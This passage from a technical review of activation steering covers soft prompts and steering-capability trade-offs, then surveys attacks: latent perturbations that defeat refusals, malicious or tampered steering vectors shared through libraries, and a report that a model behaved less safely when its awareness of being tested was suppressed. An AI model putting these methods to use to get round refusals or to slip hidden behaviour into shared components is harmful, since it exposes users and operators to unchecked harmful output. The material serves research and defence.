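Mishra and colleagues compared steering with one simple text-based attack on 572 harmful requests, counting any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success. On six models, the text attack succeeded on 77% to 99.7% of requests and steering on at least 98%. On a version of Llama-3-8B trained to withstand perturbed activations, the text attack never succeeded, while steering succeeded on 91%. For that model, the steering result would be a poor estimate of how often this text attack succeeds, although a better prompt might still work.

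The same caution applies when testers steer a model to learn how it would behave in normal use. Mishra and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude 4.5. The model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but unsafe behaviour increased when testers steered it to suppress its awareness of being tested, with a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial. That rate describes the steered model, and testers would need separate evidence to show whether the unsteered model would behave the same way if it believed a situation was real.

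### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a series of vectors that a developer trains by gradient descent and places before the text's token embeddings. It enters at the input like a text prompt, but its values can vary continuously, like those of a perturbation. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) extended the idea by training the activations of the added positions at every layer while keeping the model's weights fixed. The single input vectors that Kuratov and colleagues used to make Llama models reproduce long texts are soft prompts of length one.

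The non-surjectivity theorem does not cover soft prompts, but Mishra and colleagues still failed to reproduce a steered answer on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with soft prompts of 1 to 15 trained vectors. Kuratov and colleagues encoded 316 tokens of random words in a single vector for Llama-3.2-1B, so the search by Mishra and colleagues probably missed a soft prompt that would have worked.

In theory, changing only the soft prompt can make a single transformer approximate a wide range of functions. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any upper limit on the Lipschitz constant and any error tolerance, there is a transformer that can approximate every function between sequences of vectors within that limit, given the right soft prompt for each function.

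Their proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves finitely many functions. If there is one input and one output, each with ten levels, there are 10¹⁰ functions. The proof then constructs a transformer that contains all of these functions and uses the prompt to select which one to apply. The theorem does not show that a model trained on text can do this. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a similar result for prefixes that needs only one attention head, but that result doesn't show that training would find the right prefix.

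Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that special weights are unnecessary. They take a one-layer attention network with random weights and choose n points x_i where the target function has known values y_i. Solving linear equations gives one prompt vector per point, such that the network's output for an input x is approximately

Σ_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2b²) y_i / Σ_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2b²)

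This is a weighted average of the known values that favors nearby points, and b sets how near. With more points and a smaller b, it approaches any function that is continuous in a suitable sense. But the prompt vectors also have to get larger. In the version with fixed input and output layers, for a Lipschitz function on a two-dimensional surface, a prompt with 100 times as many vectors improves the error guarantee about tenfold and needs vectors with norms up to about ten times as large. Universality therefore doesn't carry over to a fixed perturbation budget.

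### How much a soft prompt can specify

In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) criticise universality proofs for relying on transformers constructed for the purpose. They calculate that one such transformer would need a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) neurons to memorise two input–output pairs. Their own limits on memorisation hold for any transformer.

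The first limit comes from counting. A transformer with Lipschitz constant L can't map two very similar prompts to very different outputs, so only a limited number of prompts are usefully different. If r is the largest norm of any vector and τ the tolerance, there are at most (3Lr/τ)^(dn) such prompts of n vectors. There are at least (r/3τ)^(dN) clearly different choices of N output vectors. For a prompt to be able to produce most of them, we need

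N ≤ n · ln(3Lr/τ) / ln(r/3τ)

With r = 30, τ = 1 and L = 1,000, a prompt can specify at most about five output vectors per prompt vector. This is consistent with Kuratov and colleagues getting hundreds of tokens from one vector, because each token only has to be the most probable one. That is a much weaker requirement than producing a particular 4,096-dimensional vector to within a small error.

The second limit holds for prompts of any length. Attention computes averages, so a very long prompt affects the model through the distribution of its vectors, and only finitely many distributions differ by more than the tolerance. Meyer and colleagues present this as a formal proof of why models get worse with long contexts. But their limit takes effect only at roughly (2Lr)^d input–output pairs, up to an unspecified constant. With the same r and L and d = 4,096, that is more than 10^19,000 pairs,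 so the theorem can't explain problems that occur in practice.

### Can a prefix redirect attention?

Within one layer, a prefix cannot change the proportions in which a position divides its attention among the tokens of the text. If three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prefix then takes half of all the attention, their weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Petrov and colleagues argued in 2023 that prefix-tuning is limited because a prefix can only add a bias to the output of attention.

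Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, agree about shallow models but found that prefixes change attention patterns considerably in deep ones, and that longer prefixes change them more. This is possible because the bias from one layer changes the activations that the next layer uses to compute its attention scores. The one-layer argument is correct, but it doesn't describe a whole language model.

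Prefix-tuning still performed poorly in tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues. On Llama-2-7B, with one training example per class, it reached 21% accuracy on BigBench tasks, compared with 67% for LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. They attribute this to competition within softmax, where a long prefix draws attention away from the text and a short prefix has little influence on a long text.

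Their alternative removes the prefix from the softmax and adds a learned term to the attention output, which raised accuracy to 71%. This doesn't prove that competition was the cause, because the new term is also more flexible than a prefix. The term is a vector added to the model's internal computation, and its value depends on the current activation, so it is no longer a prompt.

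## How far can steering change behaviour before quality breaks down?

In tests on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering vectors chosen so that standard benchmark scores fell by at most a few points changed the probability of the intended answer by about 12 percentage points on average. Stronger steering eventually makes the text incoherent, often before the model fully shows the behaviour.

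A developer therefore has two limits to respect, the budget ε and a limit on damage. Let D(δ) be the damage that a perturbation does elsewhere, such as the points a model loses on a benchmark, and κ the most that the developer will accept. The useful reachable set is

U_{ε,κ}(x) = { p(· | x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and D(δ) ≤ κ }

Raising ε adds nothing to this set if all the longer perturbations do too much damage. The set also depends on what D measures, so a vector can be acceptable on one group of benchmarks but not another.

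### Building a vector from contrasting examples

Suppose a developer wants to control sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They collect N questions, each with a sycophantic answer and an honest one. The model reads every question twice, once with each answer, and the developer records the activation at one layer where the answer appears. Call the two activations h⁺ and h⁻. The steering vector is their average difference:

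v = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

Both texts share the question's topic, so it largely cancels, but v keeps anything that regularly accompanies the behaviour. For example, if the sycophantic answers are also more cheerful, v will contain some cheerfulness. Adding αv strengthens the behaviour when α is positive and weakens it when α is negative.

### Fifty behaviours at one layer

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 200 examples per behaviour, added the vectors at layer 15 and tried coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 on how strongly they showed the behaviour, how coherent they were and how relevant they were to the question.

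As the coefficient grew, trait scores rose and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at large coefficients. The theory of steering strength predicts that the probabilities of individual tokens rise and then fall, but that the total probability of the target concept keeps rising. The fall in trait scores therefore probably occurs because the text becomes too incoherent for the judge to detect the trait.

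The results also depended on the type of behaviour. The table compares average trait scores from steering with those from a plain instruction to the same model, such as "You are" followed by a description.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
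| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge that a role requires. Their data are not fully consistent with this conclusion, because archetypes and style cues had the highest peaks in the sweep over coefficients, above personality traits.

Steering also scored lower than prompting on average relevance (44.0 compared with about 80) and coherence (49.3 compared with about 88). These averages cover all trials, so a developer who picked the best coefficient for each behaviour could get better scores. Building vectors from more examples also seems to help. For a "vegan" persona, vectors from larger datasets could be used at higher coefficients before quality collapsed.

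### A frontier between behaviour and capability

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) made the damage limit explicit. The study covers Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, survival instinct, preferring immediate rewards, and coordinating with other AI systems. The score for a behaviour is the probability that the model gives to the answer matching that behaviour when choosing between two answers.

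The procedure first picks the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, which was between layers 11 and 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models and between layers 17 and 19 of 28 in Qwen. It then tries nine coefficients from −2 to 2 and keeps the one with the largest effect among those that pass a capability test. A coefficient passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stays above −1, −3 or −5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. Raj then tests the chosen layer and coefficient on new questions without further adjustment.

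Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases. If no coefficient both helped and passed, the procedure left the model unsteered.

| Permitted loss | Steered at all | Passed both tests on new questions | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 77% |

At the strictest limit, 1 point, 23 of the 24 settings still changed behaviour as intended, so settings rarely failed for lack of effect. But a setting can easily fail this limit without doing real damage. Suppose steering changes 4% of the answers on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, half of them for the better. The confidence interval then extends about 1 point either side of the measured change, so the setting would fail about half the time even though it does not lower overall accuracy. Raj acknowledges that this uncertainty may partly explain the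 low pass rate at 1 point.

The effects come from the direction of the vectors. Random vectors with the same norm changed the behaviour by at most 0.4 percentage points on average in any model. Random vectors scaled to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts changed it by at most 1.4 points.

Steering vectors that passed the three benchmarks still worsened performance on other measures. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on school maths problems fell by an average of 10 points, although with only 64 problems the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.6% on average. It generally rose more for vectors that were longer relative to the activations.

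Steering one behaviour also shifted others. When the vector's norm was 20% of the typical activation norm, steering at 42% of the model's depth changed the other six behaviours by an average of about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at six other depths. Of the 28 layers the procedure selected, 15 were at 42% depth, so the best depth for steering a behaviour may also have the largest side effects.

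Free text was less predictable than a choice between two answers. A language model rated answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, again at the 3-point limit:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. For hallucination, opposite vectors raised the score equally, which suggests general disruption rather than control.

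Other steering methods face the same trade-off. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Some activation methods made the models express the target concepts more strongly than a prompt written by a language model did, but all of those methods also caused more side effects. Methods that learn their vectors by optimisation generally had a better trade-off than those that average activations.

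### Penalising the change in the output

Steering can achieve more within a given budget by penalising a perturbation's effect on the output rather than its length. FishBack does this at inner layers. Entesari and colleagues do it just before the output matrix. Their method, MISVO, searches for a separate vector u_t at every position t of the answer to raise a reward R, such as the share of tests that a generated program passes.

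For answers of T tokens, the distributions that MISVO can produce form the family

{ π_u : u ∈ ℝ^{d×T} }, with π_u(· | x, y_{<t}) = softmax(W(h_t + u_t) + b)

where y_{<t} is the answer so far and b is a fixed bias. If the search could choose any distribution over answers, the best compromise between reward and KL divergence would be proportional to π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/λ), where π₀ is the unsteered model and λ is the price of divergence. This ideal is generally outside the family, not only because of the softmax bottleneck but also because u_t is the same whatever words come before position t. The best that steering can do is to find the member of the family closest to the ideal.

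The KL divergence of whole answers, K(u), is hard to differentiate, because changing one token changes the text that all later tokens follow. MISVO replaces it with

½ Σ_t u_tᵀ H̄_t u_t

Here H̄_t is the Fisher information matrix of the output layer, averaged over texts that the unsteered model writes. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of this penalty is close to that of the true divergence:

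‖∇_{u_t} K(u) − H̄_t u_t‖ ≤ 3σ³‖u_t‖² + √V σ³‖u_t‖ Σ_{τ<t} ‖u_τ‖ + σ³ Σ_{τ>t} ‖u_τ‖²

where σ is again the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. The first error term arises because the Fisher matrix changes as u_t grows. The second covers the difference between steered and unsteered text before position t, and the third covers the effect on later tokens. All three are quadratic in the size of the vectors while H̄_t u_t is linear, so the approximation becomes accurate as the vectors shrink.

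The guarantee covers only very small vectors. Since H̄_t u_t has a norm of at most ½σ²‖u_t‖, the first error term alone can be larger than H̄_t u_t once σ‖u_t‖ exceeds 1/6. In one experiment, the final vectors caused a total divergence of 47.5 over at most 512 tokens. By the bound KL ≤ ¼‖Δz‖², this requires logit shifts with a typical norm of at least 0.6. The evidence for MISVO at this size therefore comes from experiments, not the theorem.

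In these experiments, MISVO generates 16 or 32 answers per round, scores them, and moves the vectors towards the better ones while the penalty pulls them back. It runs for as many rounds as there are answers per round, then returns the best answer found. Entesari and colleagues compared it with AISP, an earlier steering method, and with drawing the same number of answers from the unsteered model and keeping the best. They tested four models on open-ended questions and three of those models on programming tasks. MISVO had the highest mean reward in five of the seven settings and tied for the highest with the unsteered draws in a sixth, where both passed 73.3% of tests. The largest gain on programming was from 70.3% to 73.9%.

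A comparison on 100 questions with a 1.2-billion-parameter model shows the penalty's effect. The divergence is summed over tokens and measured on text from the unsteered model.

| Method | Reward | Norm of all vectors together | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on the Euclidean norm | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
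| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | – | – |

MISVO's vectors are shorter than those found without a penalty, but that explains only part of their lower divergence. If divergence grows with the square of the norm, shrinking the unpenalised vectors to a norm of 340 would reduce their divergence to about 83, still well above MISVO's 47.5. The rest must come from better directions. The comparison with the Euclidean penalty is less informative, because that penalty held the vectors close to zero and a weaker one might have done much better. The reward on these questions also comes from the same scoring network that guides the search, so some of the gain may consist of answers that the network scores highly but people would not like.

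### Correcting the error from layer to layer

An ordinary steering vector often fails to close the gap it was built to close. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* explains why in terms of control theory. Let e_k be the average difference at layer k between activations that show the target behaviour and those of the model under steering. With a vector u_k, the difference at the next layer is approximately

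e_{k+1} = A_k(e_k − u_k) + w_k

where A_k is the layer's average Jacobian and w_k collects whatever the linear model leaves out. Ordinary steering sets u_k to a multiple of e_k, which engineers call proportional control. Suppose the activation is a single number, A = 0.9, w = 0.2 and u = 0.5e. The error then settles where e = 0.45e + 0.2, at 0.36, and never reaches zero.

The remedy is to add the errors from all earlier layers:

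u_k = K_p e_k + K_i Σ_{j<k} e_j + K_d (e_k − e_{k−1})

As long as any error remains, the sum keeps growing and the correction gets stronger. In the example, K_i = 0.1 brings the error to zero. The last term responds to how fast the error changes and reduces overshooting. The developer applies these terms while computing the vectors from average activations. The finished vectors stay the same whatever the user writes, whereas the linear optimal control of Skifstad and colleagues adapts to the text.

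Even the sum can cancel only the part of w_k that lies in the range of A_k, the set of changes that some perturbation before the layer could produce. This limits reachability within the linear model, but it may matter little for a single context. Fernando and Guitchounts measured finite condition numbers for Jacobians in Llama, which implies that each of those Jacobians can be inverted and every direction is in range, though some directions would take very large perturbations.

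On 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the full controller reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama3-8B. Proportional control alone reduced it to 0.68% and 1.21%. On Gemma, this difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The full controller also had the highest Wikipedia perplexity of any method tested on Gemma, 15.2 compared with 14.0 without steering. It may therefore reach a different point on the same trade-off between toxicity and quality, with less toxicity and slightly lower quality.

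### Choosing the least harmful rotation

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the effect they want and look for the least harmful way to get it. They scale the activation h and the target direction v to length 1, and seek a new activation x of length 1 with a chosen alignment v·x = a. Many vectors meet both conditions. Their method, COAST, picks the one that minimises

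(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

which they call collateral damage. In principle, Σ is the average of ffᵀ over all other meaningful directions f, so the formula gives the average squared change along those directions. Since nobody can list these directions, Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from activations on general text.

For example, let v = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and a = 0.6, with Σ = diag(1, 9, 1), so that a change along the second axis does nine times as much damage as an equal change along either other axis. Rotating h straight towards v gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), with a damage of 0.52. The best choice is about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), which changes the second coordinate less and lowers the damage to 0.43. If equal changes did equal damage in all directions, the straight rotation would be optimal.

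On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But the points came from different steering strengths, and stronger steering raises any measure of change while lowering accuracy. Comparing COAST with straight rotation tests Σ more directly, and the gains are small. When Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with harmful requests, COAST changed the average success rate by between −0.7 and +2.1 percentage points relative to straight rotation, and average benchmark accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.3. COAST had up to 20 points higher accuracy than adding a vector at the same success rate. Because it differed little from straight rotation, most of that advantage seems to come from rotating the activation without changing its length.

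### Removing a few sensitive directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found almost no overlap between the directions in which activations vary a lot and those to which the output is most sensitive. They measure sensitivity with the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss for each behaviour is −ln p of a first word that signals it, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The main part of the Hessian is α² times the average of the pullback Fisher metric G over contexts, and the rest comes from the curvature of the layers.

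The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the "sharp" directions, along which a small change in the vector has a large effect on the output. Azizi and colleagues use 12 prompts to estimate the 15 sharpest directions, then subtract the steering vector's components along them. These components account for 1–5% of its squared norm, so the cleaned vector has a cosine of at least 0.974 with the original.

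Across three models, the cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 combinations of model, layer and behaviour tested, with 50 generated answers each. In Mistral, for example, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97 at one layer. The clearest case is a vector meant to strengthen refusals of harmful requests. Unsteered Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of them. With the original vector, it refused only 36–44%, depending on the layer, and with the cleaned one it refused 88–98%.

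Azizi and colleagues also report that steering along the sharp directions alone reverses the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions they tested, on 53–100% of inputs. But random vectors had reversal rates of 60–86% in most conditions, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The measure counts an input as reversed whenever the opposite word is more probable, even if it was already more probable without steering. The success of the cleaned vectors does not depend on this measure.

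### Unreachable target or poor vector?

Steering can fail because the target lies outside the useful reachable set, or because the vector is a poor way to reach a target inside it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists four possible causes of failure: the vector also changes other features, a constant shift is too simple, the right strength varies between inputs, or the geometry of the activations varies between contexts. All four concern the vector, so none implies that the target is unreachable.

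We can attribute a failure to the vector only if another perturbation succeeds with the same budget. In the refusal experiment on Qwen, the cleaned vector raised refusals above the unsteered rate, while the original lowered them. Both vectors were fixed and applied at the same layer, and the cleaned one was slightly shorter. MISVO provides similar evidence for vectors that change from token to token, since it achieved a higher reward than unpenalised steering with a smaller norm and a smaller divergence.

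Prompting also helps show what steering can reach, because steering at the last layer can reproduce the effect of a prompt. Suppose a prompt makes Llama 3.1 8B write like Marie Curie. At every step, we could run the model with that prompt and copy the direction of its last activation into the model without the prompt. The next-token distribution would be practically the same, and a budget barely above the activation's own norm is always enough. Steering can therefore reach the public figures in Bas and Novak's study, with text as coherent as the prompted text. This isn't a useful steering method, because it needs the prompt, and it doesn't show that a much smaller budget or a single fixed vector would be enough.

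*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) comes closest to claiming that some targets are out of reach. Billa applies the output matrix directly to activations at inner layers and measures how often the correct answer already ranks first. Across 24 families of simple questions, the highest such accuracy at any layer predicted how well an ordinary steering vector worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Billa also trains a small network to find answers that are present in the activation in a less direct form. According to Billa, an ordinary vector works if the output matrix finds the answer, steering needs a nonlinear method if only the trained network finds it, and "no method can work" if neither does.

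The last of these claims doesn't follow, because both tests show what an unperturbed activation contains, and a perturbation can add what is missing. Fort's attacks, for example, made the model output random tokens that there was no reason to expect in its unperturbed activations. The experiments on the 24 families used only ordinary steering vectors, so they predict when that method fails, not when all methods would. They do show that a failure can be due to the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, steering had no effect on factual answers at the middle layer but worked near the top.

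The frontiers that Raj measured can't separate the two explanations either. They cover one direction per behaviour, at a layer chosen before anyone looked at capability, so they are inner bounds on what steering can achieve for a given loss of capability. The comparison by Yang and colleagues covers far more methods, but a better method could still exist. Proving that a behaviour is out of reach at a given budget and level of damage would require an outer bound, and nobody has computed one for a model of this size.

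## What could an adversary with access to activations do?

An adversary with full access can make a model answer requests that it would normally refuse. In tests on two open chat models, perturbations equal in length to the activation led to harmful answers for at least 99% of requests when the attacker could try every layer. Fort's experiments show that such an adversary can also dictate long stretches of text. Most people who can influence activations have less freedom, but a cap on the length of their perturbations is seldom the reason.

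### Four routes to a model's activations

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can write any vector to any layer at any token, with no imposed perturbation budget. The only limit is that very large perturbations usually make the text incoherent and therefore useless to the adversary.

The same person can also retrain the model, which may work better. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports testing Qwen 2.5 32B on 100 harmful requests. At its highest strength, a vector built to induce harmful compliance raised the share of requests the model answered from 1% to 13%. Light fine-tuning, intended only to teach the model to notice steering, raised that share to 23% without the vector and 49% with it. Even a proof that no perturbation within some ε can cause harm would not protect a model with public weights, because it would not cover changes to the weights.

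Companies that serve a model to customers have the same write access to its activations. No technical limit applies to them either, but a dishonest operator has to keep the text fluent and helpful, or customers will notice. An honest operator can also do damage by accident if a steering vector added for convenience weakens refusals. Customers who can only send text may then get answers the unsteered model would have refused.

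Someone who supplies a steering vector gains access to a model's activations when another person installs it. Installation takes little effort, as *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on personal computers, applies a downloaded vector with a single option, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several model families. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of eight steering libraries and distribution platforms. The audit found no digital signatures, no monitoring while the model runs, and plug-ins that could read and write the residual stream at any layer.

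The software therefore sets no norm limit, and the risk of detection limits the supplier instead. The vector has to work as advertised without spoiling other text, and an unusually long one might attract attention. Suppliers who provide only example texts have less freedom, because users compute the vector themselves and the texts have to look natural. A plug-in that contains code gives its supplier more freedom, because it can apply a different vector in each context. Similar concerns apply to other shared components, including the feature-finding networks in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and the image-reading models in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026).

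The fourth route is through systems that insert vectors from other sources. A vision-language model, for example, converts an image into vectors that enter alongside the token embeddings. An attacker who supplies the image can only choose pixel values within a fixed range, so the image encoder determines which vectors are possible. This interface limit does not necessarily keep the vectors' norms small. If a system accepts ready-made vectors from outside without checking their size, only the number format limits how large they can be. Stored attention caches carry a related risk when users share them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed in *HIJACKKV* (2026) that one user's text can influence another user's answers through the stored vectors.

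### Perturbations as long as the activation

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how perturbations affect refusals in 12 open models. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, perturbed one layer at a time while it wrote its answer, and had another language model judge the results.

Gu and colleagues scale each perturbation so that its coordinates have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as those of the activation. A vector with d coordinates, mean μ and standard deviation σ has squared norm d(μ² + σ²), so the perturbation is the same length as the activation, a relative budget of ε = 1. A random vector of that length is nearly perpendicular to the activation and rotates it by about 45°, though Gu and colleagues call these shifts "minor".

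The table gives the share of requests that led to a harmful answer. "Any layer" counts a request if the attack worked at one or more layers.

| Perturbation | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, best layer | Any layer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, best layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 45% | 89% | 41% | 96% |
| chosen with gradients | 74% | 100% | 82% | 99% |

The "any layer" figures allow one attempt per layer, which is 28 attempts for Qwen. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, 95% of requests would succeed at least once. The "any layer" figures are relevant to somebody with the weights, who can keep trying. The "best layer" figures fit a supplier better, because a supplier has to commit to one vector in advance. Neither set applies to users who can only send text.

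All these perturbations have the same relative norm, so the difference between the rows comes from direction. On Llama, choosing the direction doubled the success rate at the best layer.

Random directions did less damage in another study, *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025), which first reported that they raised harmful compliance from 0% to 2–27%. The conference version gives 1–13%. The two studies used different models and settings, so there is no single rate for random noise.

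Gu and colleagues also propose a defence called Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training. It is a simple form of latent adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave well while its activations are under attack. They add random perturbations at vulnerable layers and train the model for 20 steps to still give its original safe answer. They then average the new and old weights to preserve the model's general abilities.

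Training the models with random perturbations reduced the attack's success rate, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours. The rate fell from 57% to 22% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 29% to 9% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 1 to 4 points. The tests also used random perturbations, so they don't show whether the defence would stop an attacker who chooses the direction.

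### Harm from vectors for unrelated traits

Steering vectors that were not designed as attacks can also weaken refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with ordinary vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy and openness, and counted how many of 100 harmful requests each steered model answered.

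In the most striking example, Qwen2.5-14B answered 4% of harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards "self-awareness". With a simple jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusals, the figure reached 80%.

That example is extreme. Li and colleagues report that steering without a jailbreak typically changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) later found a smaller effect in the same model, using a different judge and steering towards three traits, including self-awareness. At the highest steering strength, the rate of harmful answers without a jailbreak rose by an average of 5.2 points across the three traits. Even if the other two traits had no effect, steering towards self-awareness would have raised the rate by about 16 points, compared with 38 in the audit.

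Steering had a larger effect when combined with jailbreaks. Across the audit, it changed the jailbreaks' success rate by between -50 and +57 percentage points. Some traits made the models safer, including, surprisingly, a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.

An operator might well add a vector to make a model more helpful or to make it answer in JSON, a structured data format. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built both kinds from harmless examples and tested them on 400 harmful requests. The helpfulness vector raised the share of these requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered from 2% to 38.5%, while reducing refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 0%. Some loss of safety was to be expected, because this vector is the reverse of a refusal direction. More surprisingly, the JSON vector raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat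 answered from 0% to 11.5%.

Both vectors also helped attackers who could only send text. An automated jailbreak succeeded on 77% of requests to Llama-2 without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the helpfulness vector.

An adversary could cause harms other than lost refusals. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version and found that the resulting vectors caused harmful behaviour across unrelated tasks.

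### How much does overlap with refusal explain?

Li and colleagues explain their results by geometry. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction r largely controls refusal. It is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Suppose the model refuses whenever the reading r·h exceeds a threshold. Adding αv changes this reading by

α r·v = α ‖r‖ ‖v‖ cos θ

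where θ is the angle between the two vectors. A vector for any trait then weakens refusals if it points partly against r.

The audit supports this prediction. With one type of jailbreak, the correlation across traits between a vector's cosine with r and its effect on harmful answers was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was 0.15 with that jailbreak, but −0.82 without a jailbreak and −0.94 with another type.

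Li and colleagues tested whether the overlap caused the harm by subtracting each vector's component along r. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in harmful answers by only 15–25%. They suggest that several directions control refusal, or that later layers recreate the removed component.

Li and Kasneci instead used optimisation to find the direction whose removal best restores refusals while keeping the trait and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. They then scaled the vector back to its original length. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three traits and seven types of request, six of which used jailbreaks.

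| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The vectors in the last row had 88–113% of the original effect on the trait, depending on the model. Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm comes from a separable part of the steering vector.

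That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because removing a direction can also add something new. For example, removing the direction (1, −1)/√2 from the vector (1, 0) leaves (0.5, 0.5), whose second coordinate is no longer zero. Depending on the direction chosen, the method can turn a vector by any angle below 90°. It could therefore have added a push towards refusal, and the two Qwen models did become safer than they were without steering. The experiment does prove that a vector of the same length can produce nearly the same trait with much less harm.

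A smaller test is better evidence that different vectors do part of their damage through a shared mechanism. On Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for the three traits and removed that average from a sycophancy vector that they had not used to learn those directions. The vector then increased harmful answers by 4.7 points instead of 10.6.

Other results don't fit a single refusal direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering with either v or −v made several jailbreaks more successful, but −v should strengthen refusals if v weakens them by pointing against r. A single direction also doesn't explain the harm from random vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with r and is as likely to point towards refusal as away from it, so the harm probably comes from a more general disruption.

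Xiong and colleagues offer a complementary explanation. Safety training mostly affects how an answer begins, so a vector that changes the first few tokens can prevent a refusal from starting. Once the model has opened with "Sure" or the first bracket of a JSON answer, it tends to continue the same way. In line with this, the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models was largest at the first few tokens.

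Steering also reportedly moved about 60% of harmful prompts into the region of harmless ones, but this is weaker evidence because the figure comes from a two-dimensional map that does not preserve distances.

### A tampered vector that passes inspection

An attacker can create the overlap deliberately. Aidakhmetov and colleagues studied a supplier who shares example texts for a harmless trait, such as answering in Spanish, along with the resulting vector and a recommended strength. Before sharing the texts, the supplier replaces 4–6% of the words it is allowed to change, mostly with near-synonyms, so that the vector also works against refusal. Users who recompute the vector from the texts get the same result, because the tampering is in the texts.

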